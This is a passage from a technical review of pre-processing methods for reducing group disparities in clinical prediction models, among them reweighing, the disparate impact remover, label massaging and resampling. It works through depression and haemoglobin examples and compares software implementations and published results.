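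Similar weights have a longer history in statistics. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss samples in which researchers deliberately over-represent events such as wars or infections. If the event has a frequency of τ in the population and ȳ in the sample, the weights are τ / ȳ for events and (1 − τ) / (1 − ȳ) for non-events. Reweighing applies the same weights within each group, with the overall prevalence in place of τ. King and Zeng use the weights to make a distorted sample match the real population, whereas reweighing moves each group away from its recorded prevalence. King and Zeng also warn that the usual standard errors are severely biased in a weighted logistic regression, which makes the default confidence intervals for the coefficients unreliable.

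Experiments with real data support the derivation. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant. In their training set, 518 of 2,695 women (19%) had a malignant tumour. They resampled the data in three ways, each time making half of the records malignant. By the formula, this should raise the log-odds by logit(0.5) − logit(0.19), which is about 1.44. On test patients, the logistic regressions fitted to the resampled data overstated the log-odds by 1.32 to 1.50. Reweighing works by the same mechanism, but it changes the prevalence separately in each group rather than for everyone at once.

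*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) likewise found that weighting the cases in a logistic regression mainly moved the intercept and left the direction of the other coefficients almost unchanged. Other learners may shift less than intended. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) defines "slippage" as the difference between the shift a weight implies and the shift a trained model achieves, and links it to a limit on the number of training steps. The formula is therefore a good guide to the direction of the change in any model that uses weights, but it gives the size only under the conditions above.

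### The effect on true positive rates

A shift in log-odds changes the TPR by moving some cases across the threshold. Suppose the unweighted model gives depressed patients log-odds that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.5 for women and −0.3 for men. If the threshold is a risk of 50%, or log-odds of 0, the model detects 69% of the women's cases and 38% of the men's.

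Reweighing moves the centres to 0.23 and 0.24, so the TPR becomes about 0.59 for both sexes, which nearly closes the gap of 0.31. But the model now finds about 71 of the 120 cases in women, down from 83, and 24 of the 40 cases in men, up from 15. Overall, it finds about 95 of the 160 cases instead of 98.

The standard deviation of 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, but a calibrated model with these prevalences and almost the same centres would have a standard deviation of about 1.94. Calibration also determines the distribution of log-odds among healthy patients, so we can work out the false alarms.

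| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| FPR | 0.046 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| Share flagged | 15.7% | 13.7% | 6.0% | 8.5% |

The total number of cases found falls from about 90 to 87, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The TPRs match exactly because, in this version, depression looks the same in men's and women's records. In the unweighted model, the sexes differ only in prevalence, and the weights remove that difference. This is the exception that Pfohl and colleagues describe, in which TPR and FPR are each equal across groups but calibration suffers.

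When depression looks different in the two sexes, reweighing can create a gap in TPR or leave one in place. In the simpler version, if the men's cases had also been centred on 0.5, perhaps because men who reach a diagnosis tend to have more obvious symptoms, the unweighted model would find 69% of cases in both sexes. The weights would stay the same because the prevalences have not changed, and the shift would take the TPR to 0.59 in women and 0.85 in men, creating a gap of 0.26 where there was none. If the men's cases had been centred on −1.2 instead, reweighing would raise the men's TPR from 0.12 to only 0.25, well below the women's 0.59.

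The weights depend on four counts, none of which involves a prediction. Reweighing narrows a TPR gap when the gap comes from a difference in recorded prevalence and the group with the lower recorded prevalence also has the lower TPR. It is not designed to detect or correct other TPR gaps.

### Parity in the data and in the predictions

Reweighing guarantees demographic parity among the weighted training labels. Parity among the predictions requires a further assumption, that the predictions are close to the labels. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), a comparison of methods for fair classification, explains that if this holds and the labels are independent of group in the training data, the predictions are likely to be independent of group as well.

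In the calibrated example, reweighing narrows the gap in flag rates only from 9.7 to 5.1 percentage points and no further, because among real patients, women still have depression twice as often as men. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing also roughly halved the gap.

The weights change a model's predictions less when the features are more informative. If the features separated ill from healthy patients perfectly, the model would flag 20% of women and 10% of men with or without the weights. Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy such a model would lose if it had to flag both groups at the same rate without changing the total number of flags. When the groups make up 60% and 40% of the patients and their rates differ by 10 percentage points, accuracy falls by 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 10, or 4.8 percentage points. In the example, the model would miss 24 depressed women and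 flag 24 healthy men. Reweighing would not cause these errors in a perfect model, but it pushes an imperfect model towards them.

With weaker features, the predictions can come much closer to parity. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, the unweighted models flagged racial and ethnic minority patients more often than non-Hispanic White patients, by 23.8 percentage points on average. Reweighing cut this gap to 2.2 points and also narrowed the gap in false negative rates (minority minus White) from −0.184 to 0.018. Reweighing did less well in Kamiran and Calders's own tests, which used census data to predict high incomes. It reduced the gap in positive predictions and kept accuracy high, but their relabelling method balanced the two better.

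Reweighing may narrow a health prediction model's gap in true positive rate (TPR) between patient groups, but only as a by-product, so a team has to measure the gap on test data to find out whether it has narrowed.

### Miscalibration within groups

If the recorded labels are right, reweighing makes a calibrated model miscalibrated in every group whose prevalence differs from the overall figure. In the example, reweighing multiplies the predicted odds of depression by 0.76 for women and 1.71 for men. A woman and a man who each have a true risk of 20% would receive predictions of 16% and 30%. At a true risk of 50%, the predictions would be 43% and 63%.

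An overall calibration check could miss this because the weights leave the overall prevalence at 16% and the errors for women and men have opposite signs. In the calibrated version of the example, the average prediction is about 18% for women, whose prevalence is 20%, and 13% for men, whose prevalence is 10%. The average prediction across all patients is 16%, which matches the overall prevalence.

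Everyone of the same sex moves by the same amount, so the ranking of patients within each sex does not change. But men move up relative to women, so the AUC for the whole population can change even though the AUC within each sex does not. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) found a similar pattern in a classifier of toxic online comments. Reweighted training changed how comments about different groups ranked against each other, left the AUC within each group unchanged and roughly tripled the calibration gaps for the worst-affected groups. Online comments are very different from patient records, but this is the result a group-specific shift would produce.

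Clinical evidence on calibration comes mainly from studies that balanced the numbers of cases and non-cases, which is a larger intervention than reweighing. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested this balancing on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, using both linear and more flexible models. The AUC changed by an average of 0.01 or less, but predictions became less accurate. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080. When a condition is rare, reweighing usually causes smaller shifts than full balancing, so these figures are not estimates of the harm from reweighing, but they do show that a stable AUC does not guarantee good calibration.

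*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that Bayes' rule can correct predicted probabilities without a new model when only the prevalence differs between the training data and the target population. Correcting the shift caused by reweighing would require adding 0.27 to women's log-odds and subtracting 0.54 from men's. A single correction to the intercept, like the one van den Goorbergh and colleagues used for their resampled models, cannot fix errors in opposite directions. The separate corrections restore the original predictions, so they also restore the original TPR gap at the same threshold.

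In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) prove more generally that calibration is compatible with equalising only one type of error, such as the false negative rate. They also prove that any algorithm that achieves both does no better than randomising some of an existing classifier's predictions. In a clinic, it would be hard to defend randomly withholding accurate predictions from some women to make their results as poor as the men's.

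A more practical way to keep accurate risks is to leave the model unweighted and set a separate threshold for each sex. Under the conditions of the derivation, thresholds of 57% for women and 37% for men on the unweighted model flag exactly the same patients as a 50% threshold on the reweighed model. The doctor and the patient would still see a calibrated risk. van den Goorbergh and colleagues found a similar result for balancing. At a threshold of 50%, their model without balancing had a sensitivity of about 30%. Lowering its threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data, gave a similar sensitivity and specificity to resampling, with no damage to calibration. Separate thresholds require the clinic to know and use each patient's sex, and using other attributes in this way, such as ethnicity, may be unacceptable.

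This assumes that the recorded prevalence is correct. If doctors have overlooked depression in men, the unweighted model understates men's risk, and an upward shift may bring it closer to the truth. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies this sort of problem in theory, with training data that lack some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels. Fitting an ordinary model to data reweighted to parity can correct for the bias, but imposing demographic parity on a model fitted to the original data does not in the cases studied. However, Kamiran and Calders's weights bring both groups to the recorded overall prevalence. In the example, they would lower women's predicted risks as well as raise men's, and lowering women's would introduce a new error if their records were complete.

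## How the disparate impact remover changes feature values

Unlike reweighing, the disparate impact remover edits the feature values. It leaves the labels and weights unchanged. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues presented it in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) and designed it for decisions such as hiring, where a selection process can be discriminatory under US law because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The doctrine goes back to a Supreme Court case about an employer that selected staff by intelligence test scores and high school diplomas, both largely correlated with race.

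The disparate impact remover is based on the idea that a classifier can treat two groups very differently only if its inputs carry information about group membership. If nobody can predict patients' sex from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can flag women much more often than men.

### Predicting the group from the features

The 80% rule comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and treats a ratio of selection rates of 0.8 or less as disparate impact. Breaking the rule is not in itself illegal, because an employer can still defend the selection process as a business necessity.

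To measure how well the features reveal the group, Feldman and colleagues use the balanced error rate. This is the share of the first group that a predictor assigns to the wrong group, averaged with the same share for the second group. Random guessing gives 50%, even when one group is much larger than the other. They proved that a data set allows a classifier to break the 80% rule if and only if someone can predict the group from the features with a balanced error rate of at most

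1/2 − β/8

where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the classifier selects.

The first hypothetical depression model flagged 15% of men and 31% of women. Someone who saw only the flags could guess that every flagged patient was a woman and everyone else was a man. These guesses would be wrong for 15% of the men and 69% of the women, which average to a balanced error rate of 42%. This is below the theorem's limit of 48.1% for β = 0.15, so sex can be predicted from the flags well enough to indicate disparate impact.

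The limit follows from the same guess. A classifier exactly at the 80% boundary selects a fraction β of one group and 1.25β of the other. The guess is wrong for β of the first group and 1 − 1.25β of the second, so its average error rate across the two groups is 1/2 − β/8. The proof of the converse uses a prediction of the group as the selection decision.

To apply the test, a team trains a classifier to predict the group from the other features, measures its balanced error rate and compares that with the limit. If the best possible predictor has a higher error than the limit, no classifier that selects at least β of the disadvantaged group can break the 80% rule. In practice nobody knows the best possible predictor, so Feldman and colleagues used a support vector machine. They note that a better predictor makes the test more sensitive.

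The test is also hard to use when a model flags few people. If β is 15%, the limit is about 1.9 percentage points below random guessing, and measuring the error to within that margin takes roughly 1,400 patients per group. If β is 1%, the margin is 0.125 points, and the measurement takes about 300,000 patients per group.

The rule and the theorem concern flag rates, not the true positive rate (TPR), so a model trained on data that pass the test can still miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another.

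### Replacing each value with a common one

The repair works on one feature at a time:

1. Find the patient's rank within their own group, meaning the share of the group with the same value or a lower one.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Take the median of those values.
4. Give the patient the median in place of the original value.

In symbols, let F_g(x) be the rank of value x in group g, and let Q_h(r) be the value at rank r in group h. Then

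full repair: x* = median of Q_h(r) over all groups h, where r = F_g(x)

partial repair: (1 − λ) × x + λ × x*

The repair level λ ranges from 0, which leaves each value unchanged, to 1, which repairs it fully. Levels in between move each value a fixed fraction of the way to its fully repaired value. Feldman and colleagues call this geometric repair.

Suppose women's values for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 135 g/L, men's have a mean of 150, and both have a standard deviation of 10. A woman at 120 is 1.5 standard deviations below the women's mean, so about 7% of women have lower values. A man at the same rank among men has 135. Full repair gives both patients the median of 120 and 135, which is their midpoint, 127.5. The table also shows what happens if a model flags everyone below 130.

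| Repair level | Woman at 120 | Man at 135 | Women flagged | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 135 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 123.75 | 131.25 | 19% | 5% |
| 1 | 127.5 | 127.5 | 11% | 11% |

A repair level of 0.5 halves the distance between the two distributions and, in this case, roughly halves the gap in flag rates, from 29 to 14 percentage points. But the ratio of the men's rate to the women's is still 0.27. The ratio passes 0.8 only when the repair level exceeds about 0.91.

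Here every woman's value rises by 7.5 g/L and every man's falls by the same amount. If the groups also differ in spread, values within the same group change by different amounts. Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented exam scores that have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for women, and 400 and 50 for men. After repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A woman with an average score loses 75 points, while a woman who scored 750 loses 125.

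Feldman and colleagues prove that the median minimises the sum of the earth mover's distances between each group's distribution and the common one. The earth mover's distance is the average change in value needed to turn one distribution into the other. Each group counts equally in this sum, whatever its size, so with two groups, a group of 4,000 patients moves halfway towards a group of 40. With three groups, the one in the middle may hardly move.

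The repair preserves each feature's rank order within each group, so a woman with higher haemoglobin than another woman still has the higher value afterwards. A model that combines several features can still rank two women differently after repair, because the repair may stretch the values of one feature and compress those of another.

Feldman and colleagues also describe a combinatorial version of partial repair, which uses only values that already occur in the data. This avoids values such as 1.5 hospital admissions, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group. In their experiments, the two versions gave similar results.

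### Features whose level matters

Repair makes sense when the outcome depends on a patient's position within their group. Healthy men have more haemoglobin than healthy women, so laboratories use different normal ranges for the two sexes. Suppose an illness affects exactly the 10% of each sex with the lowest haemoglobin. Before repair, a cut-off of 130 g/L identifies all the ill women but only 23% of the ill men, and it wrongly flags 23% of healthy women. After full repair, the same cut-off identifies every case in both sexes and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of healthy patients.

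Now suppose instead that the illness affects anyone below 130, regardless of sex. The unrepaired values identify every case without error.

| Who is ill | TPR before, women | TPR before, men | TPR after, women | TPR after, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest 10% of each sex | 100% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyone below 130 g/L | 100% | 100% | 34% | 100% |

In the second case, full repair creates a TPR gap of 66 percentage points where there was none. A team could raise the cut-off on the repaired scale to 137.5, which would find all the ill women again. But the model would then flag 31% of men, and only about 7% of those men would be ill.

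The actual number of previous hospital admissions usually matters. Suppose the patient at the 90th percentile in deprived areas has had six admissions and has a 60% risk of another, while the patient at the 90th percentile elsewhere has had two and has a 20% risk. Full repair changes both counts to four. If the two groups are the same size and the model has no other information, it predicts a 40% risk for both patients. With a threshold of 50%, it no longer flags the patient whose true risk is 60%.

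For many features, normal physiology explains only part of the difference between groups. Haemoglobin differs between the sexes partly because of normal physiology and partly because iron deficiency is more common in women. Full repair removes both parts of the difference, and partial repair removes some of each, because λ applies to the whole difference. Choosing which features to repair therefore requires clinical knowledge as well as a comparison of distributions.

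A method for closing a TPR gap could target the gap directly. In *Repairing without Retraining*, Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2019) keep the classifier fixed and change the distribution of the disadvantaged group's inputs to eliminate a measured performance gap. The disparate impact remover does not use any measure of performance, so it computes the same repaired values whether the illness depends on a patient's rank within their group or on the feature's actual level.

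### Information that survives the repair

Feldman and colleagues prove that full repair hides the group when there is only one feature. With several features, they repair each separately, so the relationship between features can still reveal the group. Suppose two blood tests each have the same distribution in women and men, but the two results fall on the same side of the median in 80% of women and only 20% of men. Repair changes neither test, because each test's distribution already matches between the sexes. But a predictor that guesses "woman" whenever the two results are on the same side is wrong for only 20% of each sex.

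A team should therefore try to predict the group again after the repair, using held-out patients. A linear predictor would detect only part of the pattern in this example, so a flexible one, such as a random forest, is better.

The protected attribute must also stay out of the model. In the haemoglobin example, full repair adds a constant to every woman's value and subtracts the same constant from every man's. An unpenalised logistic regression that includes sex can offset those constants through its intercept and its coefficient for sex, so it would make the same predictions as before the repair. AIF360 leaves the protected attribute among the features in the repaired data, so the user has to drop it before training.

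Unordered categories, such as the clinic a patient attends, have no ranks. Feldman and colleagues removed them before the repair. Dropping them may lose useful clinical information, but keeping them leaves a possible proxy in place. MATLAB's *disparateImpactRemover* function leaves missing values missing, so the gaps can still reveal a patient's group if one group has sparser records.

Features with many tied values are also difficult to repair. Suppose 60% of one group and 80% of another have never been in hospital. Within each group, the patients with no admissions share a rank, so they all receive the same new value. The two repaired distributions will generally differ unless the software breaks the ties at random.

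An example in the MathWorks documentation shows how much disparity can remain after repair. A model predicts who has a high income in US census data from five numerical features, which the remover fully repairs by race in both the training and test data. Each group's rate of positive predictions, divided by the rate for White people, changed as follows.

| Group | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
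| American Indian or Eskimo | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.72 | 0.97 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Other | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 79.6%, but the disparate impact ratio for Black people remained well below the 80% threshold. Patterns across features may partly explain this. Tied values may also contribute, since two of the five features, capital gains and capital losses, are zero for most people.

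The disparate impact remover does not change labels at any repair level, so patients whose illness doctors missed are still labelled healthy in the training data. As Bellamy and colleagues explain, AIF360 computes a data set's disparate impact ratio from the labels, so the ratio is the same before and after the repair. A team has to compute the ratio from a model's predictions to see any effect.

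### Small groups and combined attributes

The size of the smallest group limits how finely the method can rank patients in the other groups. Feldman and colleagues divide each group into as many quantile buckets as the smallest group has members, and represent each bucket by its median. If one group has 40 patients and another has 4,000, about 100 patients in the larger group share each representative value, even if their blood results clearly differ.

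The values from the small group are also uncertain. With 40 women and the haemoglobin distribution above, the estimated 7th percentile has a standard error of about 3 g/L. Half of any error in this estimate passes into the common distribution, and so into the repaired values of patients in both groups.

Software also limits the number of quantiles. The MathWorks implementation uses at most 100, or the size of the smallest group if that is lower, so its example with 53 women and 47 men uses 47. The R package fairmodels uses at most 101 buckets, or the smallest number of distinct values in any group if that is lower. According to its documentation, *Disparate impact remover*, rounding values into these buckets shifts the data slightly even at a repair level of 0. An untreated baseline should therefore use the original data, and a separate run at level 0 would show how much the rounding alone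 changes the results.

A team can repair by several attributes at once by treating each combination of their values as a group, as with reweighing. Feldman and colleagues did this for sex and race in census data on 48,842 people. Repairing by both reduced accuracy about as much as repairing by whichever single attribute caused the larger loss. They say this was partly because the data set was big enough to keep every subgroup fairly large, but health data sets are often much smaller.

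AIF360 repairs features using a single protected attribute, so a user who wants to account for combinations of attributes would first have to create a column for them. The package AIF360 calls for the calculation, described in PyPI's *Sample Implementation of Gradient Feature Auditing (GFA)*, accepts several protected features and lets the user name features to leave unchanged.

### New patients need the same repair

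A model trained on repaired values also needs repaired values when it makes predictions. If a clinic entered raw haemoglobin results into the model with a cut-off of 130, the model would again flag 31% of women and 2% of men. For the man at 135, the clinic must first convert his result to 127.5, which requires knowing that he is a man. Reweighing uses group membership only during training, but the disparate impact remover needs it for every prediction, and the law may restrict this use in some settings.

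The group may also be missing or wrong in a patient's record. If the clinic recorded this man as a woman, his 135 would be at the women's median, and the repair would raise it to 142.5, moving him from just below the cut-off to well above it. Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, tested six mitigation methods using group membership inferred at different levels of accuracy. The disparate impact remover was the least sensitive to errors in group membership. But they used two standard fairness data sets and one from social media, and stable averages do not rule out large errors for individual patients. A method that changes predictions very little would also appear insensitive.

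In practice, a team should prepare the repair once and keep it:

1. Set the test patients aside and choose which features to repair.
2. For each feature, compute the quantiles of every group in the training set and the median across groups at each quantile.
3. Save these tables, repair the training data with them, remove the protected attribute and fit the model.
4. Repair each test patient and each new patient with the saved tables, according to their own group.
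5. Compare several repair levels on validation data, separate from the test set. Feldman and colleagues used steps of 0.1.

The saved tables work only if new patients resemble the training patients. If a new hospital's laboratory reports systematically higher haemoglobin, its patients' ranks will be wrong until someone updates the tables.

Not all evaluations of pre-processing methods treat the test data this way. *CausalPre* (2025), which presents a different pre-processing method, changes only the training set and leaves the test set unmodified "to reflect real-world deployment". This suits a method whose finished model takes raw values, but with the disparate impact remover it would test the model on a different scale from the one it learned. Dang and colleagues describe applying the remover to the training data and fitting the model to the result. To interpret any study of the remover,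 readers also need to know how the test patients' values were handled.

### How common software handles test data

Two of the available tools save the transformation. MathWorks stores it in an object, which the user applies to new data while supplying each person's group. According to its documentation, predictions will be inaccurate if this step is skipped. The *Disparate Impact Remover* in FairLib, a Python library, likewise learns the quantiles from the training data and applies them to both that data and new data. Its documented limitations include needing the protected attribute during both training and prediction.

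Other tools compute a new repair for each data set. AIF360 has only a combined function that fits and transforms whatever data the user passes to it. According to its documentation, this treats test data in the same way as training data only if each group's feature distributions are the same in both. In Holistic AI's source code, the fitting step stores nothing, and the transforming step computes the repair afresh each time. The fairmodels function returns a repaired table and keeps no record of how to repair another patient's values.

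When a batch is repaired separately, a patient's repaired value depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose the man with a value of 135 is in a test set where the men are less healthy than in training, with a mean of 140, while the women's distribution is unchanged. He is now half a standard deviation below the men's mean. The woman at the same rank has a value of 130, so his repaired value is 132.5 instead of 127.5. The model does not flag him, even though his original value is still 135.

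A clinic that sees patients one at a time has no batch to rank them in, so results from a separately repaired test set may not match the model's performance in use. Before deployment, a team that uses AIF360 for experiments would need to write its own code to save the training quantiles and apply them to new patients.

Software output should be checked even when the code runs without errors. In a Holistic AI tutorial on census data, a logistic regression with full repair predicted a high income 7.8 times as often for men as for women, and the difference in true positive rate was 0.43. With reweighing, the ratio was 1.8 and the difference was −0.11. Full repair should bring the ratio close to 1, so 7.8 suggests a problem with the implementation or the data. The tutorial has no untreated model for comparison and does not discuss the result.

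### The original experiments

Feldman and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, none of them about health. The first was the census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The second had 1,000 German loan applicants, split by age at 25. The third had 118 firefighters who took a promotion exam, split by race. All three data sets failed the 80% rule before repair, and repair could bring each above 0.8.

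The loss of predictive performance varied greatly between data sets. The team measured performance as balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate) in predicting the outcome. Full repair reduced it from about 74% to 72% in the census data, but from about 72% to 50% in the loan data, which is no better than chance. The team suspected that the data sets themselves explained the difference. Some partial repairs also overcorrected and gave the previously disadvantaged group the higher rate of good outcomes.

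On the census and loan data, the team reported better accuracy than earlier fairness methods at any given level of fairness. Some of that advantage may have come from the classifiers. The team's logistic regression gave equal weight to the two outcomes, and even on unrepaired data it was much fairer and more accurate than the baseline logistic regression in the earlier work.

These results showed that the repair can equalise rates of positive predictions, sometimes with little loss of performance, but they did not include TPR gaps. Later evidence from outside health is less favourable to the method. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) compared mitigation methods on synthetic records generated with formal privacy protection from census, criminal justice and simulated data. They found reweighing and two post-processing methods the most reliable. Health researchers have seldom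 tried the remover. Of the 35 studies in the review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, ten used some form of pre-processing and only one used the disparate impact remover.

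## Relabelling, resampling, suppression and learned alternatives

Instead of reweighing or the disparate impact remover, researchers can delete features, change labels, or copy and drop patient records. Newer methods use an optimiser to search for feature values or weights. Several of these methods aim for the same balance as reweighing, so this section reuses the earlier training set of 600 women (120 with depression) and 400 men (40 with depression).

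### Deleting the protected attribute and its proxies

Suppression deletes the protected attribute before training. Kamiran and Calders also deleted the features most correlated with it one at a time, retraining the model after each deletion. Suppression does not change the labels or the remaining feature values.

In the exception that Pfohl and colleagues describe, where the disease looks the same in both groups, suppression closes the gap in true positive rate (TPR). But the gap often remains because other features reveal the group. In US census data, for example, the family relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife". In health records, prostate tests and pregnancy codes are just as revealing, as are combinations of weaker clues such as height and haemoglobin. The gap can also remain because ill men have sparser records than ill women, and deleting the sex column does not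 add the missing symptoms.

Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four data sets with and without the protected attribute. Removing the attribute barely changed the gap in positive predictions in three of them: from 16.5 to 16.7 percentage points in US census data, from 40.1 to 38.1 in crime data, and from 11.1 to 9.3 in German credit data. In Dutch census data, the gap fell by about half, from 34.9 to 17.9. Deleting correlated features as well narrowed the gaps further but reduced accuracy, and almost all of their other methods gave a better trade-off.

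*A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification* (Liang, Hsieh and Lee, 2024) found that deleting race from data on reoffending made little difference, but deleting sex from US census data worked about as well as reweighing. The study's version of the census data had fewer than six features, which left few proxies for sex.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used US survey data to predict which people make heavy use of medical care. Deleting race from a neural network's inputs reduced a combined measure of the TPR and false positive rate (FPR) gaps only from 0.203 to 0.188, while accuracy stayed at 85%.

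### Swapping the labels of borderline patients

Massaging changes labels until the recorded prevalence is the same in both groups. For the depression data, the steps are:

1. Train a model on the original data and use it to rank patients by predicted risk.
2. List the men without depression, starting with the highest predicted risk, and the women with depression, starting with the lowest.
3. Calculate the number of swaps, M.
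4. Change the first M men on the list to "depressed" and the first M women to "not depressed".
5. Train the final model on the new labels.

The formula for the number of swaps is

M = discrimination × |group 1| × |group 2| / total

Discrimination here means the difference in recorded prevalence, and vertical bars give the number of patients in a group. In the example, M = 0.10 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 24. Each swap lowers the women's prevalence by 1/600 and raises the men's by 1/400, which narrows the difference by 1/240, so 24 swaps remove it. Both sexes then have a prevalence of 16%, as they do after reweighing. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slight difference in the opposite direction.

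They chose borderline people to limit the loss of accuracy, but this causes a problem in medicine. The 24 women who lose their diagnosis are those whose depression is hardest to recognise from their records, and the final model would learn to treat similar women as healthy. Among the men, 24 of the 64 cases would be patients whom no doctor had diagnosed. If depression really is less common in men, most of the 48 new labels would be wrong.

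Massaging is hard to defend even when doctors have overlooked depression in men. The formula assumes that true prevalence is equal in men and women, and it removes diagnoses from women even if those diagnoses are correct. The ranking model also learns from recorded cases, so it selects men who resemble those already diagnosed and may miss men with unusual symptoms.

Massaging makes more sense when a team knows that the labels are unreliable, as in the survey where one researcher recorded anxiety more readily than the others. Even then, reassessing some of the patients would be better. If a chart review shows which diagnoses are wrong, the team can correct those directly instead.

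### Copying and dropping patients

Kamiran and Calders proposed sampling for learners that cannot use weights. It leaves labels and feature values unchanged but changes how often each patient appears in the training data. Each combination of group and label has the same target size as under reweighing.

Uniform sampling draws patients at random, with replacement, until each combination of group and outcome reaches its target size. Preferential sampling first ranks patients by predicted risk, as massaging does. It then copies borderline patients in combinations that have too few patients and removes them from combinations that have too many.

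| Method | How depressed men come to count as 64 | How depressed women come to count as 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 40 men with a weight of 1.6 | 120 women with a weight of 0.8 |
| Massaging | 40 men, plus 24 relabelled as depressed | 120 women, minus 24 relabelled as healthy |
| Uniform sampling | 64 random draws from the 40 men | 96 random draws from the 120 women |
| Preferential sampling | 40 men, plus copies of the 24 with the lowest predicted risk | 120 women, minus the 24 with the lowest predicted risk |

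Uniform sampling wastes data if a team draws every patient with replacement. About 370 of the 1,000 patients would be left out of the new training set, including 8 of the 40 men and 54 of the 120 women with depression. A team can avoid most of this loss by starting with the full dataset and adding or removing only enough patients to reach each group's target size, such as by adding 24 copies of men with depression. The result also depends on the random draw, so the team should repeat the process with several seeds.

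Preferential sampling gave some of the best results in Kamiran and Calders's experiments. In the US census data, it reduced a decision tree's gap in positive predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. But the tree predicted income, and the team did not measure TPR gaps. In the depression example, preferential sampling would copy the records of men with subtle signs of depression, making the model better at recognising them. It would also discard the records of women with the subtlest signs, so the objection to massaging partly applies.

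Synthetic oversampling adds invented patients instead of copies of real ones. The best-known version, SMOTE, takes a patient with the condition, finds a similar patient who also has it, and creates a record at a random point between the two. For example, a 40-year-old man with a symptom score of 12 and a 50-year-old man with a score of 16 could produce a 45-year-old man with a score of 14. To apply SMOTE by group, a team would run it separately within each combination of group and label.

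The invented records are more varied than copies, but they come from the same 40 men and contain no new clinical information. Averages are meaningless for categories such as blood group, and a point between two very different patients may not describe any real patient. In the ovarian tumour study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, which did not resample by group, SMOTE was one of the three resampling methods that led to overestimated risks.

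Whichever version they use, teams should split the data first and resample only the training set. Otherwise, copies of the same patient's record can end up in both the training and test sets, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

### A sampler for several attributes

The Debiaser for Multiple Variables (DEMV) extends sampling to several protected attributes. It forms a cell for every combination of attribute values and label, then compares each cell's observed share of the data with the share expected if the label were independent of the attributes. It adds records to cells that are too small and removes them from cells that are too large until the shares match.

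In *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy in Automated Skin Lesion Classification*, Rocha and Krohling (2026) tested DEMV on three sets of skin lesions: PAD-UFES-20 from Brazil (1,474 lesions), HIBA from Argentina (1,163) and MIDAS from the United States (913). An image network first estimated the probability that each lesion was malignant. Three classifiers then combined this estimate with clinical data such as age and the size or location of the lesion. The table shows the size of the TPR gap without and with DEMV, averaged over repeated training runs. For skin type, the gap is between lighter and darker skin.

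| Data and attribute | Neural network | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20, gender | 0.083 → 0.098 | 0.108 → 0.117 | 0.053 → 0.063 |
| PAD-UFES-20, skin type | 0.195 → 0.198 | 0.041 → 0.038 | 0.200 → 0.139 |
| HIBA, gender | 0.137 → 0.123 | 0.133 → 0.105 | 0.186 → 0.190 |
| MIDAS, gender | 0.053 → 0.057 | 0.173 → 0.177 | 0.066 → 0.063 |

With DEMV, the gap narrowed in only five of the 12 comparisons, and most changes were small. Balanced accuracy changed by about 0.01 at most, so DEMV did little harm to overall performance. The test sets were small. PAD-UFES-20 had roughly 200 malignant lesions for testing, which would give each gender gap a standard error of about 0.05 if the lesions were split evenly by gender.

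The effect may have been weak because DEMV came after the image network, so it could not change the malignancy estimates the network had already produced from the original data. Like reweighing, DEMV also responds only to differences in prevalence, not to problems such as poorer images of one group.

A post-processing method had larger effects in the same study. It reduced the neural network's gender gap to 0.026 on PAD-UFES-20 and 0.086 on HIBA, but widened it to 0.085 on MIDAS. Balanced accuracy fell by 0.018 on PAD-UFES-20 and by 0.047 on HIBA.

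### Learned representations and optimised pre-processing

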